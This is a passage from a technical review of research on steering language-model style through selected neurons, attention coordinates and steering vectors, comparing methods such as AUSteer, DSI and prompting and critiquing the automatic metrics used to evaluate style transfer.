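### What this means for feed-forward neurons

When the researchers computed the persona vector from a feed-forward block's output and added it back to that output at a strength of 2.5, the trait barely changed, whichever layer they chose. This seems to count against the idea of style neurons, because if the neurons in one block supplied most of the persona, adding more of their combined output should strengthen it.

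One possible reply is that changing a whole block's output in one layer does not test the effect of changing selected neurons across many layers. Deng and colleagues changed about 43,000 neurons throughout Llama 3 8B and got trait scores close to the maximum. Each block's contribution might be too small to notice even if the total is large. Neurons within a block may also oppose each other, as Ahmad and colleagues found in their study of true and false statements. The block's average output includes both sides, so amplifying it could achieve less than amplifying only the neurons that push in the desired direction.

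The strengths may not be comparable either. A strength of 2.5 multiplies the vector by 2.5, so a shorter vector gives a weaker push. When the researchers steered only a few heads, the trait rose more slowly, so they had to extend the range of strengths. Scaling every vector to the same length would show whether feed-forward outputs point in an ineffective direction or received a smaller push.

The experiment's design also makes it more likely to find attention heads. The persona is written in the instructions at the start of the prompt, and only attention heads can carry information from there to the answer. Comparing the model under two sets of instructions is therefore likely to pick out heads that read those instructions. In sentence rewriting, too, the model has to read the target style from the prompt. But a style could also come from the model's general training, as with the polite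 and formal tone that Lai and colleagues found so hard to remove, and feed-forward neurons might play a larger part in producing such styles.

Both accounts could be true if attention heads introduce the style and neurons turn it into words. The neurons that Lai and colleagues selected are mostly in the last few layers of Llama 3. In the closely related Llama 3.1, the heads write the persona into the residual stream much earlier, at layer 14. The late neurons would then respond to style and help produce it without being its source. Researchers could test this by setting the heads' outputs to zero and checking whether the late neurons still respond differently to formal and informal text.

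### The same vector, different inputs

Steering can improve the average result and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined its effect on individual inputs (this is a different Tan from the one who studied translation models). They steered Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's persona and opinions.

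For each question, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the trait. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where negative values push against the trait, and fitted a straight line to the differences. They call the line's slope steerability. If the difference rises from −1 at a strength of −1 to 3 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

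Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half the questions had a negative slope. The average slope can still be good. For example, if half the questions had a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average would be 1, and a reader who saw only the average would consider the vector a success.

Some of the variation came from whether the trait-showing answer was labeled A or B. In some sets the vector worked much better when that answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though the researchers had used each label equally often. In many sets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

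These figures may not apply directly to style. Tan and colleagues scored the choice of one answer and added the vector at a single token, whereas style builds up over a whole text, so pushes in the wrong direction at some words could average out. But the effect of steering on free text also varies with the prompt. Konen and colleagues gave Alpaca 49 prompts that invited opinions or descriptions and 50 that asked for a fact, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. Their style vectors changed the tone of many answers to the first kind and hardly any to the second. The researchers welcome this because factual answers shouldn't take on an emotional tone, but it also means that how effective a style vector appears depends largely on the test prompts.

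*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis from Tübingen, examines what predicts these failures in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was more reliable when the differences between matched examples pointed in similar directions. In the three-coordinate example, the formal-minus-informal difference is (1, −2, 0) for the weather pair and (3, 0, 0) for the food pair. Their cosine similarities to the steering vector are 0.80 and 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. If the differences were (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), the average would be (1, 0, 0), which points in the opposite direction from the second pair's difference.

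Steering also worked better when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. Rewording the prompts used to compute the vector helped less. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that their vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered with similar success. A trait that was hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. He concludes that some traits don't correspond to a single direction, so no vector of this kind can steer them reliably.

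Researchers can easily measure agreement between the differences, since they already compute them, and could use it as a warning before steering a model. The score that Feng and colleagues use to select units similarly counts how consistently one unit moves in the same direction across pairs. However, the main results for style neurons are mostly averages over a test set, so an accuracy gain of three points could mean that three sentences in a hundred improved, or that thirteen improved and ten got worse.

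## Can a few neurons match a whole steering vector?

A few dozen well-chosen units can match or beat an ordinary steering vector on tasks with short answers that are either right or wrong. Small sets also do well in open-ended writing, but the evidence for this is weaker and little of it concerns style. A well-written prompt still beats most methods that change activations.

Small sets might work because a steering vector usually changes thousands of coordinates at once, and many of those changes may be unrelated to the intended effect. Izawa's group got better results from a vector built from three attention heads than from the usual one. The two studies with the most direct comparisons select even smaller units, single coordinates in the outputs of attention heads or feed-forward blocks. Neither study changes neurons in the strict sense, which are the hidden units of a feed-forward block.

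### One coordinate against a whole attention head

Feng and colleagues presented their method, AUSteer, at ICLR in 2026. Their first experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered 70.52% correctly without steering. Steering all 128 coordinates of one attention head in layer 27 raised accuracy to 71.56% with one existing method and to 73.70% with another, called SADI. Changing only coordinate 84 of the same head raised it to 74.53%. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones to those four lowered it.

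The researchers probably picked the best-scoring coordinate using the test data. They tried every fourth coordinate of the head, 32 in all, and describe no separate set of questions for this search. The unsteered score is also identical to the one they report for the full test set of 3,270 questions. The coordinate beats SADI by about 27 questions, which is less than one standard error, and the best of 32 attempts usually scores well partly by luck. It beats the unsteered model by 4 points, or about 3.6 standard errors, which is more than such luck would normally produce.

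So steering one coordinate probably helps, but it doesn't clearly beat steering the whole head, and it doesn't beat a standard steering vector. In Feng and colleagues' main results, adding a vector to all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream gives 74.98% on the same questions.

Yes-or-no questions are also unusually well suited to steering with a single coordinate. In an example where the right answer was "yes", raising coordinate 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, a coordinate that makes "yes" more likely on every question will raise accuracy without helping the model distinguish questions whose right answer is "yes" from those whose right answer is "no". Reporting accuracy separately for these two groups would show whether this happened.

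### AUSteer with up to 100 coordinates

The full method ranks coordinates throughout the model by how consistently they differ between good and bad examples, then changes at most 100 of them. It multiplies each selected activation x instead of adding a fixed amount:

new activation = x × (1 + α r⁺) if r⁺ > r⁻

new activation = x × (1 − α r⁻) otherwise

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the two shares from AUSteer's selection score (how often the coordinate is higher or lower on the good example), and α is the overall strength. At the strengths Feng and colleagues used, the second line reverses the activation's sign, although they describe the formula as preserving it. The best values of α in their main experiments range from 8 to 100, and r⁻ is about 0.5 or more whenever the second line applies, so the multiplier is always negative.

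The rule can also move an activation away from the good examples. With α = 10 and a consistency of 0.9, it gives the following results.

| Activation before steering | Coordinate is higher on good examples | Coordinate is lower on good examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 (raised, as intended) | −16 (lowered, as intended) |
| −2 | −20 (lowered, the wrong way) | 16 (raised, the wrong way) |

The rule therefore works as intended only when the activation is positive, but the measured results are still good. The next table compares AUSteer with a standard steering vector and with the best of the other methods, which steer whole heads or layers. Accuracy is averaged over five reasoning and maths tasks. Higher detoxification scores mean less toxic continuations. The net win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5-mini chose the steered answer minus the share on which it chose the original.

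| Model and measure | Steering vector | Best other method | AUSteer, attention | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, accuracy | 58.47 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 84.57 | 86.32 | 89.66 | 89.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, net win rate | 11.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, accuracy | 81.11 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B, detoxification | 98.75 | 99.33 | 99.00 | 99.25 |
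| Gemma 2 9B, net win rate | 23.5 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, accuracy | 80.63 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |
| Qwen3 8B, detoxification | 76.23 | 78.07 | 80.90 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3 8B, net win rate | 27.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |

The feed-forward version beats the steering vector in all nine rows. The best settings for the two open-ended tasks changed only 8 to 16 coordinates, which is striking if it holds up.

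The win rates are uncertain because they come from only 200 prompts. If GPT-5-mini rarely declared a tie, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so no single lead over the best other method is clear. The feed-forward version came first on all three models, which is more reassuring. Three human annotators also rated the texts from 1 to 5 for quality and for how well they met the goal. AUSteer beat SADI by 0.1 or 0.2 points in every comparison, but on Gemma it was level with or slightly behind a method that uses sparse autoencoders.

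The researchers also swept α and the number of coordinates separately for each task, so AUSteer's lead could come partly from tuning on the test data. They gave the other methods a similar search, and they repeated AUSteer on Llama 2 with only 100 validation examples for choosing the settings. Accuracy fell from 61.34 to 61.03 and detoxification from 89.24 to 88.49, while the net win rate stayed at 22. All three scores still beat SADI's, so tuning on the test data can't explain much of the lead.

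The choice of coordinates also matters. On Gemma, the same intervention on random coordinates gave an average accuracy of 79.08%, barely above the unsteered model's 78.21% and well below the 83.96% from selected coordinates.

Changing only a few coordinates may not be the main reason AUSteer wins. When Feng and colleagues kept the selected coordinates but shifted them by the average difference, as a steering vector does, accuracy on Gemma fell to 82.05%, which is 0.94 points above the standard steering vector. The full method was 2.85 points above it. About two thirds of the advantage therefore seems to come from multiplying the activations rather than shifting them.

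The researchers argue that steering more units does harm. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama 2 scored 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates steered, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, which was also its score without steering. It scored 75.2% with the standard steering vector, which changes 4,096 coordinates, so changing many coordinates is evidently not harmful in itself. The decline probably comes from multiplying hundreds of them by large factors.

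None of these tasks tests a style such as formality. Toxicity depends partly on content, and the win rate measures which answer a judge prefers overall.

### Searching for units that work together

AUSteer scores each coordinate separately, so it can't account for how coordinates affect one another. Ernst and colleagues designed Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), published in July 2026, to account for these effects. In their main experiments, they tried to get a model to carry out a task, such as turning a verb into the past tense, without worked examples. DSI's search has four steps.

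1. They run the model on 100 prompts with ten worked examples each and 100 prompts without any. For every coordinate of every attention head's output, they subtract the average activation without examples from the average with them.

2. They compute the gradient of the right answer's score with respect to each activation. Multiplying it by the difference from step 1 gives an estimate of how much shifting that coordinate would help.

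3. They start with the n coordinates that have the largest estimates, and shift each by its full activation difference.

4. They then adjust the set and the strength of each shift repeatedly, for up to 50 steps, to make the right answers more probable. At every step, at most n coordinates may differ from their normal values. They run this search ten times from slightly different starting points and so explore different sets.

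Ordinary gradients can be unreliable in deep networks, so step 2 corrects them. One correction applies to products, which occur in attention and gated feed-forward blocks. Suppose the model multiplies activations of 2 and 3 to get 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient credits each with the full 6, for a total of 12. The correction halves both gradients, so the credits add up to 6. Other corrections treat the normalisation divisor as a constant and replace each non-linear function with its ratio of output to input at that point.

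The same product shows why the search needs to repeat its estimates. Raising the 2 to 3 adds 3 to the result, and raising the 3 to 4 adds 2. Doing both gives 3 × 4 = 12, an increase of 6 instead of 5. A method that estimates each effect once, in the unmodified model, misses the extra 1. Estimating the second effect again after making the first change gives 3 instead of 2, which brings the total to the correct 6.

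Real units also interact. Ernst and colleagues shifted pairs of coordinates drawn from the 16 with the best estimates for translating English words into French. The best result often required shifting the two coordinates by different amounts, and some of the 16 did harm even when shifted alone. A substantial share of the coordinates chosen by the repeated search were not among those with the highest initial estimates. Choosing style neurons from the top of a ranked list could therefore miss useful ones and include harmful ones.

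### Sixty-four units on short tasks

The researchers tested DSI on twelve tasks with three models. They call six of the tasks abstractive, meaning that the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, as when the model has to name a country's capital. On those six tasks, shifting 64 coordinates in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, about 0.07% of the 86,016 available to the search, gave an average accuracy of 0.89. The best result from a function vector, a steering vector computed from prompts with worked examples, was 0.57.

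Larger shifts don't appear to explain DSI's better results, since the total size of its shifts was not consistently larger than that of the function vectors. But DSI also has the advantage of fitting its shifts to the right answers, while a function vector comes from averages. A dense vector fitted in the same way might close much of the gap. These results show that 64 coordinates are enough for such tasks, but not that a sparse intervention is better than a dense one.

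The tasks are also much simpler than writing in a style. The researchers scored only the next token, whereas a style has to last for a whole text. When they applied 32 coordinates for the past-tense task while Qwen3 8B answered an ordinary question about Annie Ernaux's books, the model kept repeating "I started reading the book in 15 pages", which is in the past tense but useless as an answer.

They traced the repetition to units that copy the input. To turn "publish" into "published", a model has to copy the verb as well as change its tense. Of the 32 coordinates, 23 were also among the 2,048 that DSI had found for plain copying.

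| Coordinates shifted | Accuracy on past tense | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| All 32 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The 23 shared with copying | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| The other 9 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A set that works for a task can thus consist mostly of units that do something more general. Style neurons could have the same problem. A set that makes a model rewrite text more formally might include units for any kind of rewriting, and these might stay active where they aren't wanted.

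### How AxBench scores steering

The most useful common test for these methods is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It covers versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each. Each concept has a short description and a set of texts that do or don't contain it. The descriptions come from labels for features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model, so they vary in kind. Some are topics, such as candy, others are single words, such as "public", and only a minority resemble styles.

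The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a version of GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, which makes it hard to do well by sacrificing one quality for another.

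| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The same average can come from very different outcomes. An average score of 0.9 might mean that nearly every answer was mediocre, or that three in five scored 1.5 and the rest failed completely.

For open-ended writing, Ernst and colleagues fitted DSI's shifts to whole example answers instead of single words, and applied them at almost every token. With larger sets of units, DSI performed about as well as recent steering methods, including ReFT-r1 and RePS, which also fit their vectors to examples. DSI lacked the large advantage it had over function vectors on short tasks, as one would expect if much of that advantage came from fitting. Open-ended writing also seems to need more units. On the short tasks, 64 or fewer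 were usually enough, while the researchers based their closer analysis of AxBench on sets of 256.

### Informal speech and other styles

For that analysis, they compared the sets for concepts that DSI steered reasonably well, with a score above 0.75. They measured the similarity of two sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one, and grouped concepts with similar sets. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one group consists almost entirely of features of casual or lively speech. The table lists the whole group, then two concepts outside it that concern more elevated writing.

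| Concept | Score | In the casual group |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or words that show enthusiasm or emphasis | 1.54 | yes |
| Imperatives and calls to action | 1.50 | yes |
| Informal words for "you" and casual abbreviations | 1.38 | yes |
| Playful sounds and onomatopoeia | 1.32 | yes |
| Surprise or disbelief | 1.22 | yes |
| Conversational expressions | 0.98 | yes |
| Elegance and elaborate style | 0.84 | no |
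| Formal language about methods and findings | 0.80 | no |

The method had no information about which concepts belong together, so the grouping of these six is decent evidence that related styles use related units in this model. It also suggests that casual features are easier to add than formal ones. Lai and colleagues found the opposite in rewriting, where Llama 3 was far better at making text formal. But the tasks differ, because an answer can satisfy the AxBench judge by including one "u" or "lol", while a formality classifier judges the whole sentence.

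The individual scores are rough. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the benchmark as using five answers to choose the steering strength and another five to score the result, and the published scores are consistent with averages of five answers. If one answer's score changed from 1.5 to 0, the average would fall by 0.3, so the difference between 1.38 and 1.22 means very little.

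The judge also checks only whether a concept is present. An answer about elegant dresses might count as containing "elegance and elaborate style" even if the prose were plain. That would repeat the problem with the "Sleepy" neuron, which made a character talk about sleep instead of sounding tired. Informal abbreviations are a safer example of style because a model can hardly use them without writing informally.

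### The 81 units that most interventions share

The 256-unit sets share surprisingly many units. Ernst and colleagues found 81 units that each appear in more than 80% of the interventions they examined, which covered 150 concepts, including casual speech, court orders and semiconductor parts. On average, these units therefore make up at least a quarter of each set.

Units that help with nearly everything can't be specific to a style. They may support writing in general, for example by making the model attend more to whatever the other units promote. The copying units in the past-tense task show how this could happen. If style works the same way, a set of units labelled "informal" contains some that support many kinds of writing and a smaller group that makes the writing informal.

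The shared units could also come from the training texts. A language model wrote the benchmark's positive examples, following a prompt that asked for the concept ["even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent"]. DSI chooses units that make these texts more probable. If the texts all share the habits of the model that wrote them, units that move Gemma towards those habits will help with every concept. The 81 units would then control that model's style rather than the style named in the label.

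Shifting only the 81 units by their average amounts would help distinguish these explanations. If the units encode the author's habits, Gemma's answers should become more like the example texts. If they only support other units, shifting them alone should have much less effect. Removing them from the informal set would then show how much of the set's effect the remaining units can produce.

Another reason not to read too much into set membership is that these units are all coordinates of attention-head outputs, and individual coordinates probably have no special meaning. DSI may therefore be more useful for steering a model than for finding its natural parts.

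### Sparse-autoencoder features as a rival

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then back again. To steer with it, researchers set one feature to a fixed value α. If the feature's current value is z and d is the direction that the autoencoder has learned for it, the layer's activation h becomes

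h + (α − z) × d

This is activation steering with a learned direction, d. "Sparse" refers to the autoencoder's list of features, while d itself usually changes every coordinate of the layer. Steering with a single feature, such as one for informal speech, would therefore not be a small intervention in the model.

*AxBench* reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the features had poor labels, which a language model had written. They instead matched features to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all.

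With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, but they still didn't fully match prompting. The comparison favours the autoencoders because the researchers discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and then kept the 50 best matches. Most Stack Exchange tags describe topics, so the result provides little evidence about whether such features can control style.

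### Does plain prompting still win?

In the original benchmark, prompting was much more effective than fine-tuning or autoencoder features. To prompt the model, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison may be unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable for someone studying how a model represents concepts, but it matters much less to someone who only wants informal text.

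Steering now scores almost as well as fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA fine-tuning and 0.867 for a "shift adapter", apparently a trained shift in the model's activations, on all 500 concepts for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a difference of 0.047 ± about 0.026. If a trained shift can come this close to changing the weights, the gap between ordinary steering vectors and fine-tuning may be mostly due to how researchers choose the vector.

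A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), tests 23 methods on Gemma 2 9B with 50 concepts and reports how much each changes the unsteered model's scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency. These are some of its results.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction-following | Loss in fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
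| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Simple prompting | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

A steering method called A-PSR now has a higher overall gain than prompting, which previously ranked first. Its lead of 0.15 is probably not just chance. If the results for A-PSR and prompting varied from concept to concept as much as those for LoRA and the shift adapter, the margin of error with 50 concepts would be about 0.08. But prompting and steering work so differently that the variation could well be larger.

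Prompting still beats LoRA and both fitted steering vectors, and it does the least damage to instruction-following of all the methods in the table. RePS and ReFT-r1 add more of the concept than the better of the two prompts, but they score lower overall because the model then follows the user's instructions less closely. Someone who wants a polite answer to a specific question would probably prefer the prompt even to A-PSR, whose loss in instruction-following is about five times as large.

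DSI performs about as well as RePS and ReFT-r1 on AxBench, so it probably trails a good prompt too, though the comparison is indirect and uses different sets of concepts. Neuron interventions have done best against prompting in the personality study by Deng and colleagues, where the two tied. That intervention changed about 43,000 neurons, so it doesn't show that a few are enough.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) develops activation steering that imitates the effect of a prompt, and also tests steering and prompting together. A small set of neurons could be fitted to do the same by choosing the activation shifts that best reproduce how the model's activations change when a prompt asks for informal text.

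## Does the control carry over to new settings without harming meaning or other behaviour?

Both neuron methods for style transfer have worked on a second model, but with new neurons selected for that model. There is much less evidence that a fixed set of neurons keeps working on new kinds of text, in other languages or after further training. It is also unclear how well the methods preserve meaning, because the usual automatic scores are poor at detecting changes in meaning.

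### What the automatic scores measure

A classifier measures style accuracy, typically by counting an output as a success if it assigns the target style a probability above 50%. Accuracy can therefore exaggerate a tiny shift, such as from 49% to 51%, or miss a large one, such as from 5% to 45%. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, also object that a classifier's score depends on its biases and ignores how toxic the input was. They compare each output with both the input and a human rewrite. An output more toxic than the input scores zero, and one at least as neutral as the human rewrite scores one.

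A style classifier does not check whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. When the method of Lai and colleagues changes the description of a slice from dry to "moist", this counts as a success in sentiment transfer, although it reverses the claim about the food.

BLEU, embedding similarity and BLEURT can all check meaning by comparing the output with the input. BLEU gives a higher score when the two share word sequences, usually up to four words long. Lai and colleagues' mistaken rewrite of "It's hot, open the window" as "Do you mind if I open the window?" shares the sequence "open the window" with its input. "Would you mind letting some air in? I'm rather warm." keeps the request but scores lower because it shares no words with the input.

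A model such as LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, and embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors. Identical sentences score 1. Lai and colleagues report that "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." score only 0.447, though the second is a good formal version of the first. A system that produced equally good rewrites with similar scores would average about 0.45. If it copied half of the sentences unchanged, its average would rise to about 0.72.

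BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, should handle paraphrases better than BLEU. But its input doesn't include the change the user asked for, so it can lower the content score because the style has changed.

For fluency, most studies use GPT-2 to compute

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If GPT-2 gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 100, the text's perplexity is 100. Nonsense can therefore score well if it is predictable, while correct but archaic English can score badly.

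### How well the scores match human judgement

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and some fine-tuned models. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) made a similar comparison on five existing datasets and a new test set. The table gives the correlations for content preservation, where 1 means perfect agreement with people and 0 means none.

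| Measure | English sentiment, Mukherjee | English detoxification, Mukherjee | Existing datasets, Pauli | New test set, Pauli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Large model as judge | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The judge was GPT-4 for Mukherjee and colleagues and Llama 3 70B for Pauli and colleagues.

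The last two columns differ because of the new test set. For each source sentence, Pauli and colleagues made one rewrite that keeps the content but changes the style greatly, and another that stays closer to the original wording but contains an error. In one flawed rewrite of a headline, China's president has lunch with Brazil's first lady instead of Brazil's president. Similarity scores tend to be higher for the flawed rewrite. They work better on the existing datasets, probably because good rewrites there happen to resemble their sources.

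The test set deliberately puts wording and meaning in conflict, so its correlations are close to a worst case. But neuron interventions can make the same kind of mistake, as with the request about the window. The results also differ by style. BLEURT's correlation was 0.46 on the formality part of the test set but only 0.05 on the sentiment part, where the correlation for embedding similarity was in the wrong direction, at −0.50.

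Classifier accuracy was a better guide. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, it correlated with human ratings of style at 0.51 for English sentiment and 0.36 for detoxification, though GPT-4's ratings reached 0.92 and 0.74. GPT-2 perplexity was almost useless as a measure of fluency, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.06. Language models can also be unreliable judges. GPT-4 reached only 0.16 for fluency in English detoxification, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on most tasks.

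Combining weak scores doesn't necessarily help. Mukherjee and colleagues took the geometric mean of the best established measures of style, content and fluency, and found that its correlation with overall human judgement was 0.32 for English sentiment and −0.04 for English detoxification. Kong and colleagues used a similar composite to rank their method first among systems for changing positive reviews to negative, so their ranking deserves little weight.

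These weaknesses have been known for some time. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) described disagreement between automatic scores and human judges, and *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) surveyed the measures in 45 papers and found no established standard.

Averaging over hundreds of sentences reduces random errors, so a large gain in style accuracy is informative even if the score is unreliable for single sentences. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the advantage that similarity scores give to copying. Lai's and Kong's groups both rely on automatic scores, so their results support claims about style much better than claims about meaning or fluency.

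### Three content scores for the same method

Lai and colleagues applied three content measures to their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 results. Their figures show large disagreements, although they concluded that the outcomes were similar. Each cell gives the score for the unmodified model, then the score for the full method.

| Direction | Main results | LaBSE, appendix | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
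| Formal to informal | 74.71 → 86.28 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.527 → 0.478 |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 62.28 → 60.92 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 0.320 → 0.386 |
| Negative to positive | 74.47 → 74.21 | 0.76 → 0.64 | 0.084 → 0.133 |
| Polite to impolite | 89.14 → 82.47 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.040 → 0.473 |

The main text describes the first set of scores as LaBSE similarity, but the appendix attributes the same numbers to a different embedding model, trained on paraphrases, and lists separate LaBSE scores. The method lowered content preservation in all twelve directions according to those LaBSE scores, but improved it in eight according to BLEURT. The largest LaBSE drop was for modern to Shakespearean English, where the BLEURT score rose.

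At least one BLEURT score also looks wrong. The unmodified model copied 34% of polite sentences word for word, which should give a high score, but the reported score is 0.040. The score for the opposite direction is 0.625, so the researchers may have swapped the two. Someone would have to read the outputs to find out whether the method preserves meaning.

### The same method on a second model

Lai and colleagues also ran their full method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The next table compares the gains in style accuracy with those on the smaller model.

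| Direction | Unmodified 70B | Full method, 70B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 81.45% | 83.83% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Formal to informal | 11.73% | 16.27% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Toxic to neutral | 48.57% | 57.28% | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Neutral to toxic | 30.57% | 33.09% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Democratic to Republican | 35.97% | 43.69% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Republican to Democratic | 49.43% | 51.26% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
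| Impolite to polite | 81.21% | 82.16% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Polite to impolite | 15.05% | 24.94% | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 64.55% | 74.91% | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 44.67% | 46.40% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Positive to negative | 77.06% | 82.39% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Negative to positive | 53.08% | 55.43% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The average gain on the larger model is 4.9 points, compared with 3.6 on the smaller one. The same three directions benefit most on both models, which is a useful replication because it would be unlikely to happen by chance. By the rough calculation used for the 8B results, five of the gains on the larger model are about three standard errors or more, compared with three of the gains on the smaller model.

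Without any intervention, the 70B model was only slightly better at the task than the 8B model, averaging less than one point higher. With the full method, it still failed about five times in six when asked to make formal text informal. The 70B model was not tested with deactivation alone.

Kong and colleagues tested their activation shift on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from a different developer, and this time scored both versions themselves.

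| Direction | Unmodified Qwen | With shifted activations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean to modern | 87.5% | 92.2% | 4.7 |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 73.0% | 83.2% | 10.2 |
| Negative to positive | 68.6% | 71.4% | 2.8 |
| Positive to negative | 85.6% | 89.8% | 4.2 |
| Formal to informal | 39.2% | 45.0% | 5.8 |
| Informal to formal | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Toxic to neutral | 98.6% | 99.0% | 0.4 |
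| Neutral to toxic | 39.7% | 57.6% | 17.9 |

Only the gains for neutral to toxic and modern to Shakespearean are clearly too large to be due to chance. In two other directions, Qwen already succeeded almost every time, so there was almost nothing to improve. As newer models get better at following plain requests for a style, neuron methods may matter only for the directions where such requests still fail.

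Neutral to toxic had the largest gain but also the largest declines in similarity and fluency, with BLEURT falling from 0.541 to 0.497 and perplexity rising from 89.69 to 105.43. BLEURT hardly changed in the other seven directions. Adding insults naturally reduces similarity somewhat, so the scores alone can't show whether the rest of the sentence kept its meaning.

In both studies, the researchers had to find suitable neurons in the new model. Neuron 500 in a layer of Llama has no counterpart in Qwen, so these tests show only that a method transfers between models.

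### New texts, tasks and languages

A stricter test would keep the same model and neurons but change the kind of text. Kong and colleagues took their formality sentences from discussions of family and relationships and tested on similar sentences, so some of their formal units may respond to the way people give personal advice. Testing the same units on business emails or news reports would help to settle this. Lai and colleagues used short sentences, so their results are weak evidence about whether the control would last through a page of text.

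Evidence from other behaviours suggests that style control could transfer poorly to new settings. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that control whether a model recalls a memorised answer or works one out. Neurons found on a task that required inference from the prompt worked poorly on arithmetic, with success rates of 15.4% and 9.3%, though they still did better than random neurons. Neurons found on arithmetic transferred better to the inference task.

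Closely related tasks can share more of a model's internal connections. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The connections that carried the effect of low numbers also worked well for high numbers, and much better than random connections. By analogy, neurons that control formality in emails might also control it in letters but fail in a legal contract.

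It is also unclear whether a formality neuron found in English would make German or Hindi more formal. Lai and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to multilingual style transfer, but the result would be hard to measure. One common score is based on how many short character sequences an output shares with a human rewrite. Protasov and colleagues found almost no correlation between this score and human ratings of fluency in five of the nine languages they tested, including English, German and Chinese. Scores from models built to evaluate translation did better, but the improvement varied greatly by language.

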